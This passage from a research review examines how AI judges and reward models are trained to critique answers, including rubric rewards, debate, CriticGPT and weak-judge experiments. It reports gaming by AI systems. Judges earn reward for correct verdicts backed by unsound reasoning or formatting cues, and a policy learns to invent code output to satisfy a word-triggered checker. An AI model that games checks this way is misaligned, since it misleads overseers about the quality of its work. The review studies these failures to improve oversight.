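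Adding up the scores from 32 sampled critiques raised the average further, to 71.0. It reached 72.8 when a second model, called a meta reward model, chose the most reliable half of the samples. But the meta reward model was trained only on whether a critique had led to the right answer, so it did not check the reasoning directly either. Even with the extra sampling, DeepSeek-GRM remained less accurate on pairs with checkable answers than a scalar model trained on the same data, at 63.2 to 66.7.

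*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge different instructions for different tasks. For a chat prompt, the judge writes a weighted rubric, explains its choice of criteria and compares the answers on them. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the full ability of ordinary chat models, so they first trained these models to imitate about 8,700 examples of reasoning by stronger models such as o3, and then applied reinforcement learning.

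The best RM-R1 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained from a model that could already reason at length. It averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8 for a 70-billion-parameter scalar model. Its lead came from RM-Bench, where it scored 83.9 and the scalar model scored 70.9. On the original RewardBench, the scalar model scored higher, 95.1 to 90.9.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used no human preference labels in *J1*. Instead, they made 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was deliberately worse. For chat prompts, a language model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version, which gave a fluent answer to the wrong request. For mathematics, the worse answer had a wrong result. To counter position bias, the tendency of a judge to change its verdict when the answers swap places, they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both orders.

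This training raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on JudgeBench from 48.6% to 60.0%, counting only pairs that it judged correctly in both orders. On pairs with checkable answers in the PPE benchmark, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9%, but on PPE's human preferences it rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The training pairs probably explain part of this difference, because learning to spot answers to the wrong question helps little when both answers are reasonable and people simply like one better.

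### Lucky verdicts

A preference pair has only two possible verdicts, so a judge with a worthless critique can still be right half the time. Suppose half of a judge's critiques are sound, and that sound critiques lead to the correct verdict 90% of the time and unsound ones 50%. If training rewards correct verdicts, it rewards 45 sound and 25 unsound critiques out of every 100, so 36% of the rewarded critiques are unsound. A mathematics problem has many possible answers, so unsound reasoning might reach the right one only 1% of the time. In that case, only about 1% of the rewarded reasoning would be unsound.

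J1's rule about order reduces the problem if luck in one order is independent of luck in the other. Unsound critiques would then succeed in both orders 25% of the time and sound ones 81% of the time, which lowers the unsound share of successful critiques to 24%. However, the rule does nothing about surface cues, because a judge that always prefers the answer with more bullet points will give the same verdict in both orders.

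In the example, sound critiques receive a higher average reward than unsound ones (0.9 against 0.5), so training should favour them. But if choosing the better-formatted answer matches the label 85% of the time, checking the facts raises the average reward by only 0.05 over relying on formatting, and the formatting cue is much easier to learn.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset of preference pairs in which people explained their choices, and counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments overlapped too little with those people gave. When the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. On competition mathematics problems, models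 very rarely gave a correct answer with invalid reasoning.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a model choosing the right answer for the wrong reasons. A user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the message that playing in advance relieves stress. Human experts preferred the second of two answers because the first left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they noted that the second omitted the "in advance" message. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer too. o3 counted the characters, noticed the missing name and acknowledged the second answer's omission, which matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini matched none of them and instead praised the second answer for its emoji, its labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters".

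Rewarding only the verdict made such critiques more common. Wang, Liu and colleagues broke the human explanations into separate reasons and measured rationale consistency, the average share of these reasons that also appear in the judge's critique. Training on verdicts alone lowered it from 25% to 21% on HelpSteer3 pairs and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. The researchers call the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that in AI safety usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training. The judges had learned an easier way to predict the labels, and nothing in these experiments suggests pretence.

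### Grading the critique as well as the verdict

Several groups responded in 2026 by making the reward depend on the critique. Wang, Liu and colleagues had the judge list its reasons in order of importance, and a language model matched them one-to-one with the human reasons. The reward is

(average precision of the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. If a judge's first three reasons match three of the four human ones, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 4, or 0.75. If two vague reasons that match nothing come before those three, it falls to (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36. The one-to-one rule stops the judge from matching several human reasons with one broad remark. The verdict has to stay in the formula, because a judge trained only on its reasons gave verdicts that contradicted them.

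This raised the accuracy of a judge built on Qwen3-14B from 70.0% with verdict-only training to 79.1% on JudgeBench, and from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench. Rationale consistency rose to 37% on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but reached only 25% on creative writing, where the untrained model scored 24%.

RM-NLHF, a method by Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus λ if the critique's main arguments agree well enough with those of a human critique. They chose this measure after checking it against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when asked only whether a critique was correct, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with the human one.

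Most preference data has no human critiques, so the researchers trained another scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for the rest. They kept retraining it as the judge changed, because its accuracy otherwise declined. In a 7-billion-parameter judge, the critique reward raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but this does not match the seven scores in its own table.)

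*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the judge receives a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a second language model confirms that its critique identifies the decisive difference between the answers. The table compares the rules, leaving out penalties for badly formatted output.

| Training reward | Wrong verdict | Right verdict, unsound critique | Right verdict, sound critique |
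|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rationale consistency | 0 | 0 | up to 1 |
| RM-NLHF | 0 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| R-Align | 0 | 0 | 1 |

R-Align gives a correct verdict reached through bad reasoning no more reward than a wrong one. But it also gives no reward to a correct verdict based on a good reason that the reference critique lacks, whereas RM-NLHF would withhold only the bonus. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same preference, but they think this matters little in practice because strong models mostly agree with the reference critiques.

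That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques and also judged whether other critiques matched them. For much of the data, it had to justify a label it was given, so a wrong label would lead it to defend the wrong answer confidently. When Gemini 3 Pro was itself the judge, only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had unsound critiques by this measure. Yet Wang, Liu and colleagues found that even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons on pairs from the same dataset. The two measures also have different requirements, since a critique can identify the decisive difference and still omit most of the human experts' reasons.

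R-Align made critiques sounder by its own measure. On HelpSteer3, 40.0% of the correct verdicts from an untrained Qwen3-14B judge had unsound critiques. Training on verdicts alone raised this share to 46.9%, while accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. R-Align lowered the share to 29.2% and reached an accuracy of 76.3%.

*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference critiques. It trains a judge on two tasks at once, choosing the better of two answers and choosing the better of two of its own analyses. In the second task, one analysis led to a correct verdict and the other to a wrong one, and the judge must pick the one that led to the correct verdict. An unsound analysis that reached the correct verdict by luck therefore still counts as good. With the numbers from the earlier example, 64% of the analyses with correct verdicts would be sound, compared with 17% of those with wrong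 verdicts, so the training signal would be noisy but usually right.

In use, the judge writes eight analyses and takes the most confidently worded one as an anchor. It then compares the other seven with the anchor and decides the verdict by a vote among those it prefers. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 72.7% before training, 73.5% with ordinary verdict training, 75.2% with the second task added and 76.4% with voting. Voting requires 15 outputs per verdict instead of one. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose more, from 54.3% to 64.5% across five benchmarks.

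Mathematical proofs allow a more direct check, because a claimed flaw is either in the proof or not. A verifier can correctly reject a bad proof while citing an error that doesn't exist, and a reward based only on the final score would reinforce that false criticism. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and verifies proofs, trained with a second check called meta-verification. This checks whether the problems the verifier reports are real and penalises it for invented ones. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that this largely reduced invented flaws. DeepSeek then used the verifier to train the proof writer, which also learned to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them.

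None of these methods guarantees that the verdict depends on the written critique. A judge could pick the answer with better formatting and then write the reasons a human expert would probably give. It would earn the full reward whenever that answer was the right choice.

### EnGRICH

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to get more out of a small number of human critiques. A single similarity score tells the judge that a critique was poor but not what it missed. EnGRICH instead turns the human critiques into lists of keypoints, which are the specific observations that a good critique of the pair should contain. It uses two helper models during training:

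1. The rubric generator reads the prompt and the two answers and writes a list of keypoints. It learns from lists that a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted from human critiques.
2. The verifier compares the judge's critique with the list. It labels each keypoint as a match, missing (if the critique omits it or covers it incompletely) or incorrect (if the critique gets it wrong).

(Here the rubric grades only the judge's critique, not the policy's answers.)

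If m keypoints match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision, m / (m + e), and recall, m / (m + u + e). Suppose a critique gets three of five keypoints right (m = 3), omits one (u = 1) and misstates one (e = 1). Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and the score is 6/9, or 0.67. If the critique had left out the misstated keypoint, the score would have been 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

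The judge's reward is −1 for badly formatted output, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λ × Keypoint-F1 for a right one. If λ were 0.5, the critique above would earn 1.33 with a right verdict and 0 with a wrong one. Li and colleagues withhold the keypoint bonus from wrong verdicts because the judge could otherwise collect reward by listing likely keypoints without using them to decide. RM-NLHF has the same restriction, and its average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8% without it.

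The bonus also lets the judge learn from GRPO groups in which every verdict is right. Rewards based only on verdicts provide no training signal in such groups. With the bonus, training makes the better critiques more probable.

If every verdict in the group is wrong, no critique gets the bonus either. EnGRICH then has the judge revise one failed attempt, using the keypoints and the verifier's labels but not the correct verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original. In a group of eight, a revision with a reward of 1.33 would get an advantage of about 1.17, and the seven failures would each get −0.17. But because there are only two possible verdicts, the judge can reach the right one just by switching its verdict, and Li and colleagues don't require the revised critique to be better.

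The rubric generator continues to train alongside the judge. It gets a higher reward when its keypoints give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts than to critiques with wrong ones. For pairs with a human critique, its scores should also rank critiques with equally correct verdicts in the order implied by the human keypoints. The other pairs have only labels, so a critique that reaches the correct verdict by luck can still teach the generator the wrong keypoints.

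Li and colleagues trained judges on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. The table gives accuracy on seven benchmarks for judges they trained in three ways: on verdicts only, with RM-NLHF, and with EnGRICH.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, verdict only | Qwen3-4B, RM-NLHF | Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH | Gemma3-12B, verdict only | Gemma3-12B, RM-NLHF | Gemma3-12B, EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
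| HelpSteer3 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.9 |
| RM-Bench | 73.8 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| SCAN-HPD | 74.6 | 75.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| HREF | 56.2 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 66.9 |
| LitBench | 63.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| WQ-Arena | 56.1 | 57.0 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| Average | 65.9 | 66.3 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 |

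EnGRICH scored highest on every benchmark with both base models, by about 3 points on average. Its 4-billion-parameter judge scored nearly as high as a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, which averaged 69.8. RM-NLHF did no better than verdict-only training in these tests, a weaker result than its developers reported.

Removing parts of EnGRICH from the 12-billion-parameter judge shows how easily a critique reward can fail. Without the Keypoint-F1 bonus, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 68.2%. When the bonus was kept but the rubric generator stopped learning before the judge's training began, accuracy fell to 66.7%, slightly below verdict-only training. When Li and colleagues applied critique supervision only to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the judge averaged 67.4%, the same as with no critique supervision. Wang, Wang and colleagues had also found that giving a bonus on only some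 of the data made their judge worse than verdict-only training, perhaps because pairs with and without the bonus then reward different behaviour.

The critiques improved along with the verdicts. When the full EnGRICH judge reached a correct verdict on HelpSteer3, its critique was unreliable 17% of the time by GPT-5.5's assessment, compared with 26% without the bonus.

### Policies trained with the improved judges

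Liu, Wang and colleagues left the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, and the main ReflectRM experiments evaluated only the judge. Four of the 2026 papers also trained policies.

Lai and colleagues began with two judges of nearly equal accuracy. RRM-32B, which was trained on verdicts, chose the right answer in 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, and Qwen3-14B, without such training, did so in 74.1%. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound critiques, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward rose in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests. The one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

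The same policy averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training, 59.4 after training with the paper's own 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge, and 61.7 after training with the R-Align version. Across the paper's own judges, the policy's final average correlated strongly with how often the judge was right for a sound reason (0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark). Its correlation with plain accuracy was only 0.22 to 0.38. The comparison included few judges, most of them from two base models, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

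The policy's gains came entirely from three tests of conversation and open-ended requests, which are graded by language models. On Arena-Hard, for example, its score rose from 26.5 to 60.2. On the other five tests, which cover mathematics, science, code and precise instructions and have exact answers, it scored slightly lower than before training. Those scores fell less with the R-Align judge than with the verdict-only judge.

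Wang, Liu and colleagues compared two 30-billion-parameter judges, one trained only on verdicts and the other on both verdicts and reasons. The policy trained with the second judge scored clearly higher on creative writing prompts (69.1% against 62.0%), but on difficult general prompts the confidence intervals overlapped (21.2% against 19.1%). Wang, Wang and colleagues compared their two policies directly. The one trained with the RM-NLHF judge won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four language models as evaluators. Its margin ranged from 23 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro to about 5.5 with Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Kimi K2.5. It also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for length does not explain the result.

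Li and colleagues' policy test includes IFEval, which uses a program rather than a language model to check whether answers obey precise instructions. A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only judge and 87.1% after training with the EnGRICH judge. Training with the EnGRICH judge also produced larger gains than the verdict-only judge on two general tests graded by language models.

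Li and colleagues and Wang, Wang and colleagues each trained their policies for only 100 steps, a fifth as many as InstructGPT. Overoptimisation may not show in so short a run. The helper models and reference critiques are no longer used at this stage, so nobody grades the judge's critiques of the policy's new answers. The four papers compare the finished policies, but they do not track whether the judge's critiques stay sound as the policy's answers change.

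## When does a critique from another model help a weaker judge?

If a policy is more capable than its judge, a judge that writes its own critiques will miss many of the policy's remaining mistakes. A stronger model could write the critiques instead, and the judge, whether a person or a weaker model, would only have to check them. Suppose a program sorts lists correctly unless two entries are equal. Finding this bug may take hours of testing, but once a critic suggests trying the list 3, 3, 1, the judge can confirm it in a minute.

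To help a weaker judge, a critic has to name something the judge can check. If it says only that a program handles unusual inputs badly, the judge must either search for the fault or trust the critic. A critic can also do more to expose a wrong answer than to confirm a right one, since a single failing input proves a program wrong, but a program that passes one test may still have faults.

### Debate and recursive reward modelling

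In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) considered training a system to point out flaws in answers, but a person may not be able to tell whether a claimed flaw is real, and an objection to the claim may be just as hard to assess. They therefore proposed a debate in which two agents take turns making short statements and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess these statements but doesn't have to think of the passport problem unprompted.

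Write H(q, x) = 1 if the judge accepts answer x to question q. Without a critic, training looks for an answer that the judge accepts:

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

With a critic, the answer also has to survive every possible objection y:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further reply in a debate adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues compare this to complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. A judge that runs in polynomial time (roughly, a fast algorithm) can check proposed solutions to problems in the class NP. If both debaters play perfectly and the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

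Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a given 100-digit number. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is also wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 330 splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

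Real debaters do not play perfectly, so the debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question. In their one experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But unlike a critic describing what a program does, these agents could not misreport a pixel.

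*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which already-trained models help people grade the next one. To train a model to write fantasy novels, a person would have to read every draft. Assistant models could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, so the person can train an assistant for it with an ordinary reward model.

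The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since grading the answer is as hard as working it out, though grading becomes easier if the model must also explain its answer. They leave open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next model. If no assistant checks some aspect of the work, the policy may change that aspect in any direction.

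### Critics for human graders

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One model-written summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game. Labellers found about 50% more flaws when they were given up to eight critiques from a model than when they worked alone. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries with this help, compared with 54% without it.

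Labellers might have accepted false criticisms. To check this, the researchers asked the writers of some summaries to plant a subtle flaw, and later to assess other labellers' criticisms. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

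Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain all the flaws it can detect. They sampled two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued both answers, and they took the one whose valid criticism people judged less serious. On summaries, choosing by ratings gave better answers than choosing by critiques, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. On addition and multiple-choice reading questions, critiques worked better.

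The gap on summaries may have a harmless cause. For instance, a model could learn to recognise a careless writer's style without identifying a specific flaw. But if a model can detect a real flaw and doesn't describe it, a judge who relies on its critiques won't learn of the flaw. The summaries were also fairly easy to grade, taking labellers at most about ten minutes each, so the experiment did not test answers that people struggle to evaluate.

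*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to criticise code. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Because the contractors knew where each bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

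Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the known bug, covered all serious problems, and invented problems or raised trivial ones, and on how helpful it was overall. Because people are more consistent within one comparison than across many, the researchers used these ratings only to rank the four critiques, and then fitted Elo scores to the rankings.

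Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The natural errors were probably easier for people to find than the inserted bugs, because a person had already caught each of them.

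CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating many critiques of each answer and keeping the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

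Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.6. A bonus of 0.1 per comment favors the short critique, 1.2 to 1.1, while a bonus of 0.2 favors the long one, 1.6 to 1.4. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting of the bonus, because they deleted many of the false claims and remained about as thorough.

The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing this would have meant collecting labels and training a policy at every setting, which was too expensive. They did not train any policy on the assisted labels. They warned that critics might remove some human biases from the labels and introduce consistent new ones.

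CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated flawless, most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second labellers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Selection probably explains part of this difference, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

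### A weak model as the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) replaced the human judge with a weaker model. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. Both kinds of task have exact checks, so the researchers could tell whether each of the judge's verdicts was right.

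A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of speeches, the weaker judge approves or rejects the solution. This is compared with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In many earlier debate experiments, the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, so debate may have helped mainly by passing on evidence. Here the judge sees the whole problem and solution. The critic is also free to agree, so it never has to attack a solution it thinks is correct.

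The table shows the verdicts of Qwen3.5-35B on the work of the larger Qwen3.5-122B, converted from the published error rates to 1,000 solutions.

| Solutions | Approved, no critic | Rejected, no critic | Approved, with critic | Rejected, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 correct | 702 | 35 | 703 | 34 |
| 263 wrong | 160 | 103 | 87 | 176 |

The critic made almost no difference to the verdicts on correct solutions, but it cut the number of wrong solutions approved from 160 to 87. Accuracy rose from about 80% to 88%. That understates the change, because a judge that approved everything would already be right 74% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives correct and wrong solutions equal weight. For each of the two groups, they computed

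F1 = 2 × right verdicts on the group / (2 × right verdicts on the group + all wrong verdicts)

and took the average. Without the critic, F1 is 0.88 for correct solutions and 0.51 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.70. With the critic, the values are 0.92 and 0.74, and the average is 0.83. A judge that approved everything would score only 0.42.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings. In the table below, "judge alone" means the judge saw only the solution. The checking column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some verification of its own, listing consultancy first and then debate. The last column compares debate with consultancy.

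| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Errors, judge alone | Errors, critic | Judge checked for itself | Macro-F1 change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 22% | 11% | 99% → 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 24% | 9% | 88% → 91% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 37% | 22% | 100% → 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 17% | 20% | 82% → 31% | +1.4 |
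| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 25% | 24% | 67% → 53% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings, where the share of all solutions that were wrong but approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no detectable difference in the other two, although the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 for the small Qwen judge. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B depended partly on the prompt. With a simpler one, consultancy worked better and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points.

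### What the successful pairings had in common

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps if the critic classifies solutions more accurately than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the three successful pairings, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge. The gpt-oss critic made more errors than its judge, and the Qwen3.5-35B critic made about as many as Qwen3-4B.

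Whether a critique helps depends on how much better the critic is than the judge at checking solutions. In all five pairings, the critic was better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them, but this was not enough on its own, because the judge is also better at checking than at solving.

One programming problem shows how a judge can use a critique. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, or to report that no such tree exists. The proposed program treated s as too small only if s was below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. With a critic, the judge worked out the lower bound itself and tested the program with n = 3 and s = 3. The program built a tree with a sum of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

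The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on a problem about blocking points on a grid. The program printed 4 for n = 0, where the right answer was 1, and the critic raised that case. The judge wrote a table of checks that listed a special rule for n = 0, which the program did not have, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Critics also make false claims. On code, they objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of all cases, often after tracing the program incorrectly. On the logic puzzles, the figure was below 2%, probably because a judge can easily check a false claim about a rule against the example grids. Letting the judge run the code might remove much of this difference, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

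Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions. If the critic's advantage had nothing to do with the results, the three largest advantages would still fall on the three successful pairings one time in ten. In every pairing, the conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also used more capable models in general, which might explain their results. Claude Opus decided whether each judge had done its own checking, and no person verified its ratings. The fall from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss is probably too large to come from rating errors, but the smaller differences are less certain.

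A further test supports the idea that the critic's advantage over the judge matters. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy and stayed at about 0.83 in debate. This reduced the benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler prompt, the benefit was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

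In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critique was within 3 points of the critic's own. A developer who trusts the critic could therefore use its verdict as the reward, without the judge. The judge is useful mainly when the developer does not fully trust the critic, but the experiment did not include a critic that tried to mislead.

A weaker critic can help a stronger model revise its answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of the problems from two years of the AIME mathematics contest critiqued the work of a model that solved 71.67%. After revising, the stronger model solved 75%. The gain was only two problems out of 60, but a strong model can plausibly use a good objection and ignore a bad one.

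### One critique or a full debate

Most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. For the large Qwen pairing, a single critique used about half as many tokens per problem as a full debate (31,000 against 60,000) and gave a slightly higher macro-F1 (0.85 against 0.83). Adding a second consultant to defend a separate solution, rather than a critic, did not reliably improve the judge's verdicts on code, and made them worse for Qwen3-4B.

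Later speeches added little to the labels in this experiment. In the theory of debate, an agent avoids a false claim because it expects its opponent to refute it. These models had no training in debate, so they had no chance to learn this. The result therefore does not refute the theory, and later speeches might still be useful if developers trained the debaters on the outcome.

Debate also did badly in an earlier experiment by the same group. On BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the judge approved 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. The researchers attributed this to flaws in the benchmark. Their review flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, including tests that contradicted the instructions. One task asked for a series that included the first and last days of a range, but the test expected one day fewer. Both debaters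 followed the instructions and the judge agreed with them, so the benchmark counted its verdict as a false approval.

### Why false approvals do more harm in training

Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts and did not train a policy with them. Other research suggests how such errors affect training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of mistakes in automatic rewards. If the mistakes are random, they multiply the average learning signal by

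J = 1 − (share of wrong answers approved) − (share of correct answers rejected)

For the Qwen3.5-35B judge without a critic, J is 1 − 160/263 − 35/737, or 0.34. With the critic, it is 1 − 87/263 − 34/737, or 0.62. So if the judge's mistakes were random, the critic would nearly double the signal. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exact factor.)

This formula treats the two kinds of mistake alike, and within one update they can do equal damage. Suppose a policy writes two correct answers, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D. The table shows the advantages that GRPO gives them.

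| Answer | No mistake | Judge rejects B | Judge approves C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1.00 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| B (correct) | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| C (wrong) | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| D (wrong) | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

Either mistake lowers the combined advantage of the correct answers from 2 to about 1.15. The two mistakes diverge over many updates, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge approves. If the judge rejected B for its unusual format, the policy will use that format less, and the mistake will become rare. But a mistake like approving C for a confident opening phrase will spread, because the policy will use the phrase more.

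In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such mistakes into an exact checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the policy learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. When it approved wrong answers that were close to correct, nearly every answer earned the reward by about step 50, and learning stalled.

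When a checker approved every answer containing a certain word, the loss of accuracy depended on the word. With a perfect checker, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", which a policy can add to a correct solution, and to 0.6% when it was "python". In the "python" case, the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output instead of doing the working that would have led to the right answer. The rate of false approvals before training was a poor guide to this loss, since a policy that rarely uses a word can learn to use it every time.

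Random mistakes are much less dangerous. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted rewards at random while training a model to write code. With noise rates of up to 20%, the average result was within one percentage point of training without noise, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Random false approvals may do somewhat more harm than random false rejections. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a policy scored 20.8 after training with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals.

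There are exceptions in both directions. In another study, weak unit tests raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. In a third, correcting false rejections raised a policy's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

The harm from the 87 wrong solutions that Qwen3.5-35B still approved would therefore depend on whether they shared a feature that a policy could learn to produce. In at least 89% of the remaining false approvals that Elasky and colleagues reviewed on the logic puzzles, the judge had accepted the proposer's rule and checked it only on the proposer's worked examples. A policy could learn to exploit this by presenting a tidy rule with well-chosen examples. The critic might not stop it, because at least 85% of the critics' own false approvals also came from accepting the proposer's framing.

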